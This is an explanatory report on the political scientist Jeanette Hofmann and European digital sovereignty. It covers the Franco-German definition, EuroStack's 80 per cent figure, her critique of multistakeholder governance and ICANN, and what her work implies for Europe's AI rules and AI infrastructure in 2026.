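# Jeanette Hofmann on European digital sovereignty

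## Who is Jeanette Hofmann, and what is European digital sovereignty?

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who has studied internet governance since the 1990s. Internet governance is the making of the rules, standards and decisions that coordinate the internet across borders, and she has also taken part in it on German, European and United Nations bodies. Digital sovereignty, a term whose scope is disputed, is the ability of a state, a union of states, firms or citizens to decide for themselves about the digital technology they depend on. The German government and the European Union have both made it a policy goal because their administrations and companies rely heavily on American cloud services and Asian chips.

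Sovereignty has traditionally referred to a territory, but the internet is a worldwide network with common technical standards that lets data cross borders. A government that wants more control over the technology on its soil therefore has to decide how far to interfere with a network it shares with the rest of the world.

### Career and posts

Hofmann first worked on technology policy. Her 1992 doctoral thesis examined the implicit theories behind German policymakers' interpretations of regional modernisation. She began studying the internet in 1995, in a project group at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and led a programme on internet governance there from 2000 to 2007, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. She then spent three years at the London School of Economics, at a centre for the study of risk and regulation.

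Her practical experience includes the UN World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005, and the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly UN meeting that grew out of it. The forum makes no binding decisions, but it is the best-known venue for multistakeholder governance, the idea that governments, companies, engineers, researchers and civil society should all take part in making the rules. From 2010 to 2013, she was an expert member of the German Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Internet and Digital Society, where members of parliament sat with outside specialists. She also belonged to a European Commission expert group on the platform economy from 2018 to 2020.

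Those last two appointments are over, but her main posts are not. As of late 2026, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann* gives four of them:

- head of the group "Politics of Digitalization" at the WZB, which she has led since 2013
- founding director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, where she has been a director since April 2012
- professor of internet policy at the Freie Universität Berlin, since 2017
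- principal investigator at the Weizenbaum Institute, for the research group "Technology, Power and Domination", since September 2022

She co-directs the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), which listed her as a research director in its 2025 staff list. She also sits on the German steering committee of the Internet Governance Forum.

The Weizenbaum group's work comes closest to the topic of sovereignty. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Technology, Power, and Domination*, the group studies how control over technology shifts power, how civil society groups develop other ways to shape and regulate technology, and how national and regional strategies of regulation and support compare. Hofmann leads the group with Lena Ulbricht and Clara Iglesias Keller, so its publications don't necessarily reflect her own views.

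### Whose sovereignty, and over what

In international law, the sovereign is a state. The UN Charter protects its territory against outside force, and the state is free to choose its own political and economic order. When people speak of "digital" sovereignty, they often mean the sovereignty of someone other than a state. In her explainer *Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Esther Görnemann of the Weizenbaum Institute calls the term a "political high-value word", meaning that nobody can be against it and politicians can attach it to almost any measure without promising anything verifiable. She still thinks the term has a use, and proposes to recover it by asking who is to become sovereign and over what. The examples that follow come mostly from the version the institute published in April 2026.

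For a *state*, the clearest example is espionage. When the US National Security Agency listened in on Angela Merkel, the German government lost control over who had access to its information. For a *firm*, the danger is losing a supplier. In 2019 the US Department of Commerce ordered Google to end its business with Huawei, and the Chinese manufacturer could do nothing about an American ministry's decision on an American company. For a *citizen*, the issue is what others do with personal data. Someone who joins a free social network cannot see what the operator infers from their clicks and contacts, and cannot easily refuse it.

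The object of sovereignty varies just as much. Görnemann divides digital technology into a physical layer, a code layer and a data layer. The physical layer includes microchips. American companies design many of the most advanced ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and no country could currently produce enough on its own. Sovereignty over the code layer concerns who may change a program. The owner of an Apple II computer in 1977 could write and alter its software, while an iPhone owner chooses from the apps Apple allows in its store. On the data layer, a government may require records about its residents to stay on servers inside the country, a policy called data localisation.

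These distinctions matter because a gain for one party can be a loss for another. Data localisation increases a state's control. In Russia and China, where governments have taken it furthest, it has also made the population easier to monitor and censor, leaving citizens with less say than before. A politician who promises "more digital sovereignty" without saying who would benefit leaves out the part people would disagree about.

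Most European advocates of digital sovereignty do not want full self-sufficiency. Europe has no significant deposits of the rare earths that electronics require, and will keep importing them. Its dependence on American cloud companies is different, because it grew out of years of purchasing decisions and other decisions could reduce it. For Görnemann, a choice between several suppliers may be enough.

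### From the Snowden disclosures to the Franco-German definition

In the 1990s, "cyberspace sovereignty" meant nearly the reverse of what it means today. Writers such as John Perry Barlow, who published a declaration of independence for cyberspace in 1996, held that the network should be free of governments altogether. This changed in Germany in the summer of 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, disclosed the extent of American surveillance. Calls for digital or technological sovereignty have since appeared regularly in German government strategy papers, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats.

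An early proposal from those months, "Schengen routing", would have kept data travelling between two points in the Schengen area from leaving it. Deutsche Telekom stood to profit. Supporters of the proposal soon dropped it, partly because internet traffic is too international for it to offer much protection, and partly because they feared internet fragmentation, the splitting of the network along national, legal or commercial lines. Similar arguments returned with Gaia-X, a European project for cloud and data infrastructure. According to *European ambitions captured by American clouds digital sovereignty through Gaia-X?* (2026), the project included the dominant foreign cloud providers whose position it aims to challenge.

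By the early 2020s, heads of government, including Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz, commonly used the phrase. The interviewer in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Europe must have the courage to set its own digital standards* thinks it reached a wider European public with Donald Trump's second term and the Berlin summit. The German and French governments hosted that summit on 18 November 2025, and Deloitte Legal's *Europe's path to digital sovereignty* lists its themes as regulation, funding, infrastructure and closer cooperation.

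The hosts then worked on a shared definition of digital sovereignty. A task force from the German digital ministry, the chancellery and the French directorate for enterprise spent some months on a joint paper, which both governments published on 17 June 2026. The German ministry's announcement, BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), includes the full text. The paper defines digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" in an independent, self-determined and secure manner. This is meant to let the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation act independently and keep the final decision over its own processes.

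Six dimensions make this more concrete. The first is the power to enforce one's own conditions, for example by using a provider whose parent company is headquartered in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a "trusted international partner state". The second is the skill to design and use technology, and the third is the ability to create economic value from it within Europe. The remaining three are technical: protection of sensitive data, systems that a user can replace at reasonable cost, and resilient infrastructure, including computing capacity for AI. Strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, and requirements rise with the risk of the application. A foreign-owned service might do badly on ownership and still pass if a customer could leave it easily and the data were not very sensitive. The two governments give no weights for the six dimensions, so much depends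 on the assessor's judgment.

The governments acknowledge that the paper is not legally binding, obliges no member state to spend money, imposes nothing on private purchasers and excludes defence and national security. They do not acknowledge its other gaps. Citizens are missing from the list of those who are to act independently and appear further down, under economic capabilities, as people whose basic digital literacy needs strengthening. Trusted partners are defined as countries that respect human rights, democratic principles, the rule of law and basic data protection, but the governments name none, so it remains unclear whether an American company qualifies. Although the governments reject isolation and want Europeans to be better represented in standards bodies, they do not discuss what their criteria would mean for the internet as an open, global network.

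People still disagree about the term "digital sovereignty", despite agreement between two governments. In *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the organisers of a session at EuroDIG, a European discussion forum on internet governance, asked whether "autonomy", "resilience" or "governance capacity" would describe Europe's goals more accurately.

### EuroStack and the 80 per cent figure

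EuroStack, the most ambitious of the plans put forward in the name of sovereignty, proposes European alternatives at every layer of digital technology, from chips and cloud services to AI. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, promotes it with the Centre for European Policy Studies and other partners. Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone wrote its main report, published in February 2025. Hullin (2025) summarises the programme on the foundation's behalf in *Digitale Souveränität erreichen*. He wants exchange schemes for technical staff, a "Buy European Act" to steer public purchasing towards European products in critical fields, and a sovereignty fund for open-source software, security and hardware. He also warns against weakening the EU's existing laws on digital services and markets, which he regards as the only current means of restraining the large technology companies.

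The initiative is also behind a number that now turns up in many speeches and papers, namely that Europe imports about 80 per cent of its digital technology. Its wording has not been stable:

| Who | When | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mohn, Bertelsmann Stiftung | April 2025 | over 80% of digital technologies and infrastructure in Europe are imports |
| Hullin, Bertelsmann Stiftung | December 2025 | over 80% of critical digital technologies depend on non-European providers |
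| Köhler-Geib and colleagues | July 2026 | Europe imported 80% of its IT infrastructure and technologies as of 2025 |

Brigitte Mohn used the number at the foundation's annual press conference to explain why the foundation had helped start EuroStack (*Statement Brigitte Mohn*, 2025). Hullin attributes it to "our analysis" and refers readers to the February report. Fritzi Köhler-Geib, Claudia Plattner and Kristina Sinemus later repeated it in *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, a paper on the Bundesbank's website, but gave it as 80 instead of "over 80".

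An import share would be the proportion of what Europeans buy that comes from abroad, presumably by value, whereas a dependence share would count the technologies in which foreign suppliers dominate, so a cheap component could weigh as much as the whole cloud market. Hullin does not explain which he means or how the total was calculated. The figure is a fair indication that dependence is widespread, which plenty of other evidence supports, but it should not be read as a trade statistic.

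It should also not be confused with similar numbers from two surveys, which describe what managers think about their own companies. ZEW's *Schwerpunktstudie Digitale Souveränität* (2021) found that over 80 per cent of companies felt technologically dependent on non-European suppliers or partners. A few days before the Berlin summit, the industry association Bitkom reported in *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025) that 89 per cent of German firms that import digital goods or services consider themselves dependent on those imports.

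### What Hofmann has published on the subject

Hofmann's own contribution to this debate is harder to identify than her career would suggest. Web searches for her name with "digital sovereignty" and related terms found no article, talk or interview in which it is her main subject. No title in the Freie Universität Berlin's selection of her publications contains the word "sovereignty" either. She may still have addressed the subject, since web searches easily miss remarks in the German digital-policy press or in conference recordings.

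Two works with links to Hofmann are not exceptions. *Was heißt digitale Souveränität?*, edited by Glasze, Odzuck and Staples, collects essays on what the term means for individuals and states. It belongs to a series that Hofmann edits with three colleagues, but she did not edit the book itself. The Weizenbaum explainer quotes her once, in a passage about the power of platforms. The quotation, from 2020, is about network effects, the tendency of a network to become more valuable as more people join. Growing infrastructures, she wrote, create "a more or less uncoerced compulsion to connect to them". That helps explain why Europeans came to depend on a few large providers without anyone forcing them, but she does not say in the quotation whether governments should build their own infrastructures.

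The remaining material is indirect, though there is a fair amount of it. On internet governance, Hofmann wrote a 2016 article about multistakeholder governance, whose title describes it as a fiction that people put into practice, and a 2017 article with Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz on coordination and regulation. She also contributed an essay to Schünemann and Harnisch's *Wer regiert das Internet?* (2015). The American scholar Milton Mueller wrote the article in the same issue on whether sovereignty exists in cyberspace. Her writing on infrastructure includes the handbook chapter *Digitale Kommunikationsinfrastrukturen* (2020) and a 2022 article on how digital infrastructures are changing. She also published an essay on democracy and artificial intelligence in 2022. In 2024 she discussed "Responsible AI" on stage at the Berlin conference re:publica, according to re:publica's *Jeanette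 Hofmann*.

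## How does she judge the call for digital sovereignty, and does it fit with an open, global internet?

How Hofmann would judge digital sovereignty can, for now, only be inferred from her work on related subjects. Since the early 2000s she has compared the democratic promises made for the internet's rule-making bodies with how those bodies reach decisions, and has found a wide gap. She is therefore unlikely to defend today's open, global internet as a democratic achievement that sovereignty would ruin. She does not seem to favour handing control back to states either, since in 2020 she objected to what several governments were doing with coronavirus apps.

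Whether digital sovereignty fits with an open internet depends on the policy. A ministry can move its files to a European cloud company without changing the internet's common standards, but a government that forbids data to cross its border makes the internet less open.

### The multistakeholder "fiction"

Multistakeholder governance is the main alternative to leaving the internet's rules to states. Hofmann examined it in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (2016) and in a shorter, updated version, *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020). She calls it a fiction, though not a lie. In a working paper with the same title as the 2016 article, she explains that the term gives coherence to a reality that is often messy and ambiguous. People who believe in the fiction set their goals and judge their organisations by it, so it changes what they do.

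The multistakeholder model has roots in the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers have sat together since 1919. Later bodies, such as the Forest Stewardship Council of 1993, typically replaced the trade unions with civil society groups. The word "multistakeholder" reached internet governance in 2005, at the UN World Summit on the Information Society. It offered a middle ground in a dispute over public or private regulation of the internet that had paralysed much of the negotiation. This compromise postponed an argument about state authority that advocates of digital sovereignty have now reopened, although Hofmann does not make that connection.

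Hofmann finds three promises in the story that supporters tell about multistakeholder governance. The first is representation for people affected by international rules, including weaker groups with no access to negotiations between governments. The second is democracy, with communities of interest that organise online replacing territorial constituencies. The third is better results, because companies and civil society bring expertise and money, and can shame governments that violate privacy or free expression. The democratic promise is the hardest to reconcile with sovereignty, because a sovereign state gives people a say based on where they live or their citizenship, while a multistakeholder body gives a say to the people a matter affects.

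There is little evidence that the multistakeholder model works. Hofmann reviews case studies, many of them from environmental policy, and most report disappointing outcomes. Pattberg and Widerberg, for example, surveyed partnerships for sustainable development and found that most had neither produced new global norms nor improved compliance with existing ones, and had done little to include marginalised groups. To explain why the model remains popular, Hofmann draws on the historian Hayden White, who argued that scholars arrange facts into the same plots that novelists use. She reads the multistakeholder story as a romance, in which the struggle for a good cause leads to at least a hopeful ending. The faults of international politics are real, and the idea of extending democracy beyond the nation state is attractive enough that people hold on to it despite contrary evidence.

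Her main example is the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN summit created as an explicitly multistakeholder body. The summit sorted participants into governments, businesses, civil society and intergovernmental organisations. Civil society and the engineers both complained that these categories misrepresented them. The categories determine how many committee seats and panel places each group gets. Civil society, the model's keenest supporter, has had the most trouble agreeing on a common position. Milton Mueller, whom Hofmann cites, reports that participants spent "countless hours" holding the groups together.

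They have not agreed on what the forum should produce either. Some want concrete recommendations, while others value the dialogue because it brings expertise and norms closer together. When Hofmann wrote in 2020, no study had measured the forum's effect. Supporters mostly judged it by how open its procedures were, which she takes as a sign that the process had become an end in itself.

Hofmann is persuasive about the inner workings of multistakeholder bodies, which she has watched for years as a participant, but less so about how they compare with the alternatives. Much of her evidence on results concerns forests, dams and development, and she does not compare these bodies with treaty organisations that faced the same problem. She concludes that multistakeholder bodies may fail where governments negotiating among themselves have already failed. Advocates of sovereignty can use her work to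 show that the present arrangements disappoint, but not that states would do better.

### ICANN and the limits of authority without a state

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a harder test than the forum because its policies are binding. The Californian non-profit, founded in 1998, oversees the domain name system, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. The US Department of Commerce wanted a private body, independent of government control, to make the rules.

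ICANN's original bylaws reserved nine of the 19 seats on its board for directors chosen by internet users. In 2000, users filled five of those seats in the first worldwide online election. Hofmann stood as a European candidate, according to ICANNWiki, so she knew the election from the inside but also had a stake in it. She and Schattschneider then produced the first German-language study of the vote, *Verfahren der Willensbildung und Selbstverwaltung im Internet* (2002). It analyses ICANN's structure through its bylaws, then follows the election from planning to polling.

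ICANN gave up direct elections in 2002, and Hofmann wrote a German paper about the episode, whose title translates as "The Short Dream of Democracy on the Net". In CircleID's *Open Ends Civil Society and Internet Governance Part I*, her interviewer said the paper reached the sombre conclusion that nobody had learned anything from the failure. She still kept working within ICANN, and in 2004 and 2005 she was a voting member of its nominating committee, which appoints directors whom users might otherwise have elected.

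By 2020 Hofmann found that ICANN had become more open, but that the power to decide had not moved. Its most formal policymaking procedure has at least 15 steps, including several rounds of public comment. The board then decides on advice from ICANN's staff, whom she describes as a very influential but informal filter. She finds it striking that participants rarely blame the multistakeholder model and instead fight for more accountability within it, as in the long negotiations over the "Empowered Community", a mechanism that lets ICANN's member groups overrule the board on certain matters. In her view, multistakeholder governance at ICANN is a long-term agenda and still falls short of the basic democratic standards of a nation state.

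The United States also supervised ICANN, through a Commerce Department contract that lasted until 2016. In a study of changing statehood, Hofmann (2007) places ICANN under a heading that translates as "self-regulation in the shadow of state supervision". For its first 18 years, a body meant to show that the internet could do without a sovereign answered in part to one government. This supports a modest version of the case for European sovereignty, that a network can be open to everyone and still depend on one country. Hofmann is not known to have drawn that conclusion.

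Internet addresses are a clearer example. The older addressing standard, still in wide use, allows only about 4.3 billion of them. Five regional registries, which are non-profit associations of network operators, hand them out under rules that their communities write. The registry for Europe also serves the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, so its region matches neither a state nor the European Union. When addresses began to run short, these associations had to decide who would get the rest. The title of Hofmann's 2010 study of the shortage, as EconBiz lists it, calls the debate a "constitutional dialogue". This suggests she saw it as more than a technical supply problem, perhaps as a dispute over who may make the rules, but the title alone is limited evidence of her view.

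### Sovereignty as the next story

Hofmann thinks politics cannot do without stories like that of multistakeholder governance, and that when one fades, another takes its place. She does not ask anyone to abandon this model, but she wants researchers to take a less romantic view of such stories, including the ones they help to write.

Digital sovereignty looks like a possible successor. Its advocates also start from a real problem, Europe's dependence on a few foreign suppliers, and offer a hopeful ending that people with quite different aims can share. Hofmann has not said this herself; it is an application of her method. Pohle and Thiel (2020) come close to this reading in *Digital sovereignty*, concluding that in politics the term has become more of a "discursive practice", a way of talking that shapes policy, than a legal or organisational concept. Hofmann sits on the managing board of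 *Internet Policy Review*, which published their essay, but the argument is theirs.

Her method would also give critics a way to test official definitions. The French and German governments promise self-determined control over technology. To test that promise, a researcher would ask questions much like those Hofmann asked about ICANN's board. For a ministry's cloud contract, for example, the researcher would find out who made the decision, who could object to it and whether the people whose data the ministry holds had any part in it.

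She has taken part in the institutions she criticises. The Weizenbaum Institute lists her as a co-chair of the High-Level Executive Committee of NETmundial+10, a 2024 meeting that followed up a 2014 conference in Brazil. The declaration from the 2014 conference had recognised the multistakeholder approach as the general basis of internet governance. Her role fits the view that a fiction can be worth trying to put into practice. The 2024 meeting's joint statement is poor evidence of her personal opinion on internet fragmentation, because we cannot tell from her role which parts she wrote or would have worded differently.

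### What states do with the technology they control

Data localisation in Russia and China has shown that a state can gain control at its citizens' expense. Hofmann came close to the same concern in *Digital Tracking as a Political Program*, a short comment dated 4 April 2020, when Germany was debating whether to use an app against the coronavirus.

She compared what other governments had introduced. Singapore's TraceTogether used Bluetooth to register people who had stood within two metres of each other for more than 30 minutes, and alerted them if one tested positive. The Polish app required people in quarantine to photograph themselves at home within 20 minutes of a request, or risk a visit from the police. In China, Alibaba and Tencent built "health passports" that rated each person green, yellow or red, and only people with a green code could enter public spaces.

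Governments facing the same virus had chosen very different tools, so Hofmann concluded that surveillance was a political programme that neither the emergency nor the technology made unavoidable. She knew of no evidence that it worked better than extensive testing, good health care and a population willing to keep its distance. She argued that democracies can count on a good deal of voluntary cooperation, which monitoring is likely to undermine. A voluntary app that respected data protection seemed possible to her, and she pointed to a European initiative that had started work on anonymous notifications three days earlier.

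Hofmann describes such apps as the instrument of choice of authoritarian regimes, but her examples include South Korea and Taiwan, which are both democracies, so the type of regime explains less than she suggests. Her main point still holds, and may even be stronger, because democratic governments can choose intrusive surveillance too.

For digital sovereignty, the comparison suggests that a country can have capable technology companies of its own and leave its citizens with less freedom, as happened in China. A European state with a home-grown cloud would still have to decide what it may do with the data. Hofmann does not discuss dependence on foreign companies in the text, but it soon proved important. Germany had favoured an app that stored contact data centrally. Apple would not give such an app the Bluetooth access it needed on iPhones, and at the end of April 2020 the German government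 switched to a decentralised design. An American company had forced an elected government to change course, but the result was better for privacy, which suggests that state control does not always protect citizens.

### Can Europe reduce its dependence without splitting the network?

People have feared that sovereignty will break up the internet since at least the plans for "Schengen routing". A 2016 post on the website of Hofmann's institute, HIIG, described a study of proposals from that period, which ranged from localised routing to European IT security brands. The partly EU-funded study found that most would fail to achieve their aims and could even threaten the open internet. The post cannot be taken as Hofmann's own opinion.

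Ten years later, supporters of sovereignty have a better answer. At EuroDIG in Brussels in May 2026, speakers described Europe's reliance on foreign cloud providers, platforms and AI systems as a strategic vulnerability for its democracy as well as its economy, according to Digital Watch's *EuroDIG 2026 debates Europe’s path towards digital sovereignty* (2026). They also called for an open and interoperable internet, and for resilience without "digital nationalism", according to a summary of the session. The strongest form of their argument is that openness and dependence are separate matters. If sovereignty means being able to choose among providers, as Görnemann's explainer suggests, it relies on common standards, because customers can only switch between providers whose systems work together.

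This largely answers the worry about technical fragmentation, since a French hospital that changes its cloud provider can still exchange data with a Canadian one. The reply also reveals a gap in Hofmann's work on governance, which covers who takes part in making rules more than who owns the equipment. Discussion at the Internet Governance Forum, however inclusive, would not have given a European ministry a second cloud supplier.

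The speakers had less to offer on accountability. They wanted to base Europe's approach on human rights, democratic values and multistakeholder governance, but Hofmann had found the results of multistakeholder governance modest. A European provider is subject to European courts, which is an advantage over ICANN as it was in 2000. But its customers still have no vote on what it does, and a choice of providers helps them only if they can afford to switch.

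Some participants wanted to go beyond choice and pressed for faster and more assertive action, even if critics call it protectionist. A rule that favours European suppliers divides the market, though it leaves the technical standards untouched. If the United States, India and Brazil answered with similar rules, the internet would remain one technical network and data could still cross every border, but companies would find it harder to sell their services abroad.

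## What does her work imply for Europe's AI infrastructure and AI rules?

European governments must decide whether Europe should own AI infrastructure (the chips, data centres, cloud services and models on which AI applications run) and how to make and enforce rules for AI built by companies elsewhere. These decisions are separate because a country can fine a foreign company without owning data centres, and owning them doesn't ensure good regulation.

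Hofmann's documented remarks are mostly about rules. They suggest that she would judge European AI policy by the rights it gives citizens and by whether authorities enforce those rights, more than by the supplier's nationality. One can only infer her view on ownership, and without much confidence.

### Can Europe enforce its rules on American companies?

In late January 2025, four weeks before the German federal election, Hofmann discussed the Digital Services Act at a panel on disinformation. This EU law requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to democracy and act against them. According to the extracts in Publix's *There’s a very real danger that the digital public sphere will serve*, Hofmann said nobody knew whether the European Commission would step in if a platform did too little to protect younger users, or whether the penalties would hurt. She also asked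 what the Commission would do if Donald Trump demanded an end to the law and threatened punitive tariffs.

She was speaking about platforms, but the same doubt applies to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever its headquarters are, so Europe can regulate the models Europeans use without having a leading model of its own. But enforcing it requires a Commission willing to fine an American company while Washington objects. European ownership of AI infrastructure would do little to weaken a tariff threat, which works because Europeans want to sell cars and machinery in the United States, and they would still want to even if German ministries used a French cloud. Ownership would help if Washington threatened to cut off AI services.

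Some of the pressure on the AI Act comes from inside Europe, which Hofmann's question about Trump does not cover. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain, who work for a Berlin digital-rights group, write in the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) that the German government tends to argue for deregulation in Brussels.

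Curd Knüpfer, who studies right-wing media and sat on the same panel, thought regulation had wrongly started by treating giant platforms as inevitable. He would have stopped such companies from forming. His argument is closer to one about ownership than anything Hofmann said in the published extracts.

### Self-determination as a citizen's right

Hofmann has also worked on what the rules should contain, as one of the initiators of the Digital Charter. Academics, politicians and journalists drafted this proposal for fundamental rights in the digital age for the European Union. *Digital-Charta soll Kanon europäischer Bürgerrechte neu interpretieren* (Hofmann, 2017) opened a series of posts about the charter on the blog of Bavaria's media regulator. As the title indicates, the charter was meant to reinterpret Europeans' existing civil rights.

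The first version, from late 2016, had separate articles on algorithms and on artificial intelligence. People affected by an important automated decision could demand a human review. Only humans were to make ethical decisions, and a person or company would always be responsible for what a self-learning machine did. A group wrote the text, and Hofmann's part in the wording is unknown.

The charter assigns self-determination to the individual, whereas France and Germany's 2026 definition of digital sovereignty omits citizens from those who are to act independently. If a bank's software refused someone a loan, the charter would give that person the same claim whether the software ran in Frankfurt or in Virginia. The person could also make a similar claim against a German public authority. A government could meet the Franco-German criteria by moving the software to a European provider, but that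 might not help the applicant.

The charter carries limited weight. It never became law, and EU data protection law already restricted purely automated decisions when the charter appeared, so its main novelty was proposing to make that protection a fundamental right. It also offers nothing to a hospital whose foreign supplier switches off a service, because a right to have a decision reviewed doesn't keep the system running.

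### What the disinformation lecture implies for AI rules

Hofmann is wary of technological explanations for political problems. Her clearest statement of this is a lecture she gave in Frankfurt on 1 July 2025, which epd medien, a German news service on media policy, published as "Eine erzählende Gegenmacht" (roughly, "A narrating counter-power"). According to Medienanstalt Hessen's *Ver-rückte Wahrnehmungen, ver-rückte Wahrheiten* (2025), her thesis was that the spread of disinformation reflects an erosion of trust in democracy. She said there was no robust scientific evidence that disinformation changes people's behaviour. In remarks the organisers released the day before the lecture, in Medienanstalt Hessen's *Desinformation ist im Kern politisches Handeln* (2025), she argued that the debate had gone wrong early on by blaming platforms and algorithms alone instead of treating disinformation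 as a symptom of democratic decay.

Her explanation starts with whom people trust. In epd medien's *Internetexpertin* (2025), she said that people long trusted particular persons, and that the institutions of knowledge that they trusted instead emerged only in the 20th century. Populists are reversing this. Their supporters identify with a charismatic leader and see nothing wrong in his lying. Hofmann's example was Trump's claim that migrants in Springfield were eating cats and dogs. Many people who adopted the story did not care whether it was true because, as she had explained in January, passing on such a story shows which side a person is on.

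At Publix, Hofmann also said that the few available reports for Germany found that between two and seven per cent of the population come into direct contact with disinformation on social media. To explain why first-time voters in three eastern German states swung to the far-right AfD, she pointed to places where public transport hardly exists and the nearest doctor is 50 kilometres away, rather than to TikTok, which commentators had blamed. She also objected to the idea that disinformation comes from abroad, citing a domestic example, Friedrich Merz's claim that refugees made it impossible to get a dentist's appointment.

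Hofmann holds platforms partly responsible for disinformation. When the television journalist Nicole Diekmann asked her in Frankfurt about the role of social networks, Hofmann replied that they offer political actors good formats for disinformation, which traditional media often spread further. The civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union quotes her as saying that platforms certainly contribute, but that the real danger often lies with governing parties.

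The argument explains well why fact checks achieve so little, but it is weaker on whether technology makes matters worse. Disinformation may still have an effect despite the lack of evidence that it changes behaviour. Clara Iglesias Keller, Hofmann's colleague on the January panel, said that it rarely changes votes but is very effective with particular political groups. Even if disinformation is a symptom of a deeper problem, it can make that problem worse. The exposure figures also date from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has since made convincing fake video much cheaper to produce.

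None of these statements was about AI law, so what follows is inference. If Hofmann is right, a duty to label AI-generated images will help people who want to know whether a picture is real but do little about people who share it out of loyalty. A European language model would not solve the problem either, since it could write a false story about refugees as easily as an American one, and German politicians and newspapers could still spread it. Hofmann would not necessarily oppose AI rules, though. In January 2025 she worried that penalties for platforms might be too mild. Her argument concerns only disinformation, so it has no bearing on rules for software that sorts job applicants or grants loans, where the system itself makes or prepares the decision that does the harm.

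### The case for owning AI infrastructure

Advocates of ownership can point to the danger of losing access to foreign models, which neither fines nor rights remove. In June 2026, two models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, suddenly became unavailable because of US export controls, which the US government lifted at the end of the month. In *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), the German digital-rights campaigner Markus Beckedahl describes the episode as one of a series of shocks, each followed by relief and then by more dependence. The AI Act does not let the EU force a foreign company, let alone a foreign government, to keep a model available.

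There is also an economic reason, as Köhler-Geib and colleagues expect digital sovereignty to help decide where value is created and who can shape new technology. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a 20-billion-euro fund for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe has no chip designer that competes with Nvidia at this level, so even a publicly funded centre would depend on an American company for its most important component.

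Nvidia uses the idea as a sales argument. In a conversation published as *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers, and the opacity of consent* (Couture, Toupin and Borbach, 2025), Sophie Toupin recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, popularised the term "sovereign AI". The company defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. In 2025, the Canadian telecoms company Telus announced that it would work with Nvidia to turn two data centres into "sovereign AI factories". Toupin asks how an American partner affects Canadian sovereignty, and whether the resulting AI would still be sovereign if workers in Brazil or Morocco had labelled the training data.

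Hofmann's 2020 remark about network effects helps explain why such partnerships are attractive. Developers write software for the chips most others use, so every new data centre with those chips gives the next buyer another reason to choose them. The remark could support public investment in an alternative or, equally, a warning that few users would move to one.

### American investment in Germany, autumn 2026

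The German government is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology companies while inviting them to invest more. On 19 and 20 October 2026 it held its first investment summit in Berlin to attract more private investors from around the world, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Investitionsgipfel in Berlin* (2026). Chancellor Merz said companies wanted to invest 800 billion euros in Germany, according to ntv's *Merz* (2026). The government also struck an AI deal with Nvidia, Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026) reported, and Amazon pledged 16 billion euros for the following year.

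The official reasons are mainly about growth. dpa-AFX's *Merz nach Investorengipfel* (2026) reports Merz as saying that the government was determined to give Germany "a big boost". *Digitalgipfel* (2026) reports that he announced more AI infrastructure and computing capacity at the Digital Summit at the start of November. Ehbauer and Kolain quote him as saying that Germany can be sovereign only as a front-runner. They report that he wants Germany to develop its own models, but that German companies must use foreign ones until then or lose ground to competitors. In its June announcement of the Franco-German definition, his digital ministry (BMDS) had said the goal was to reduce technological dependence and support European solutions. That goal is compatible with using foreign models if the dependence is temporary.

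Critics doubt that it is. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, Beckedahl (2026) writes that Amazon already spends almost 16 billion euros a year in Germany, so the pledge mostly covers its running costs. He puts the government's contribution to the Nvidia deal at 300 million euros for chips. In his later article, he writes that the government also hopes enough American data centres on German soil would tie the two countries together so closely that nothing could happen to Germany. He cites no official for this, and it may be his own reading. His figures on public spending are stronger evidence. The federal government pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licences and invests a small double-digit number of millions in alternatives. As the country's largest IT customer, the state could create a market for European and open-source suppliers by ordering from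 them reliably.

Much of this criticism comes from one small group, since Beckedahl also co-wrote Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026), which accuses Merz of largely abandoning the sovereignty goal. But the critics are right that locating a data centre in Germany gives limited protection. An American-owned data centre near Frankfurt is subject to German law and cannot easily be moved, but its owner must also obey American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that the company stores abroad. Local servers would probably not have kept Mythos and Fable available in June either.

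Several of Hofmann's arguments apply to the case, though she is not known to have commented on it. Her point about network effects fits Nvidia's investments in German start-ups, which Beckedahl says will draw them into the company's ecosystem. Each start-up may have good reasons to accept the money, but together they make it harder for the next one to choose another supplier. Beckedahl also reports a plan for Germany's intelligence services to share secrets through Google's cloud software, and he worries that whoever controls the updates could blackmail the state. Hofmann's comparison of coronavirus apps raises the further question of what the services may do with the information.

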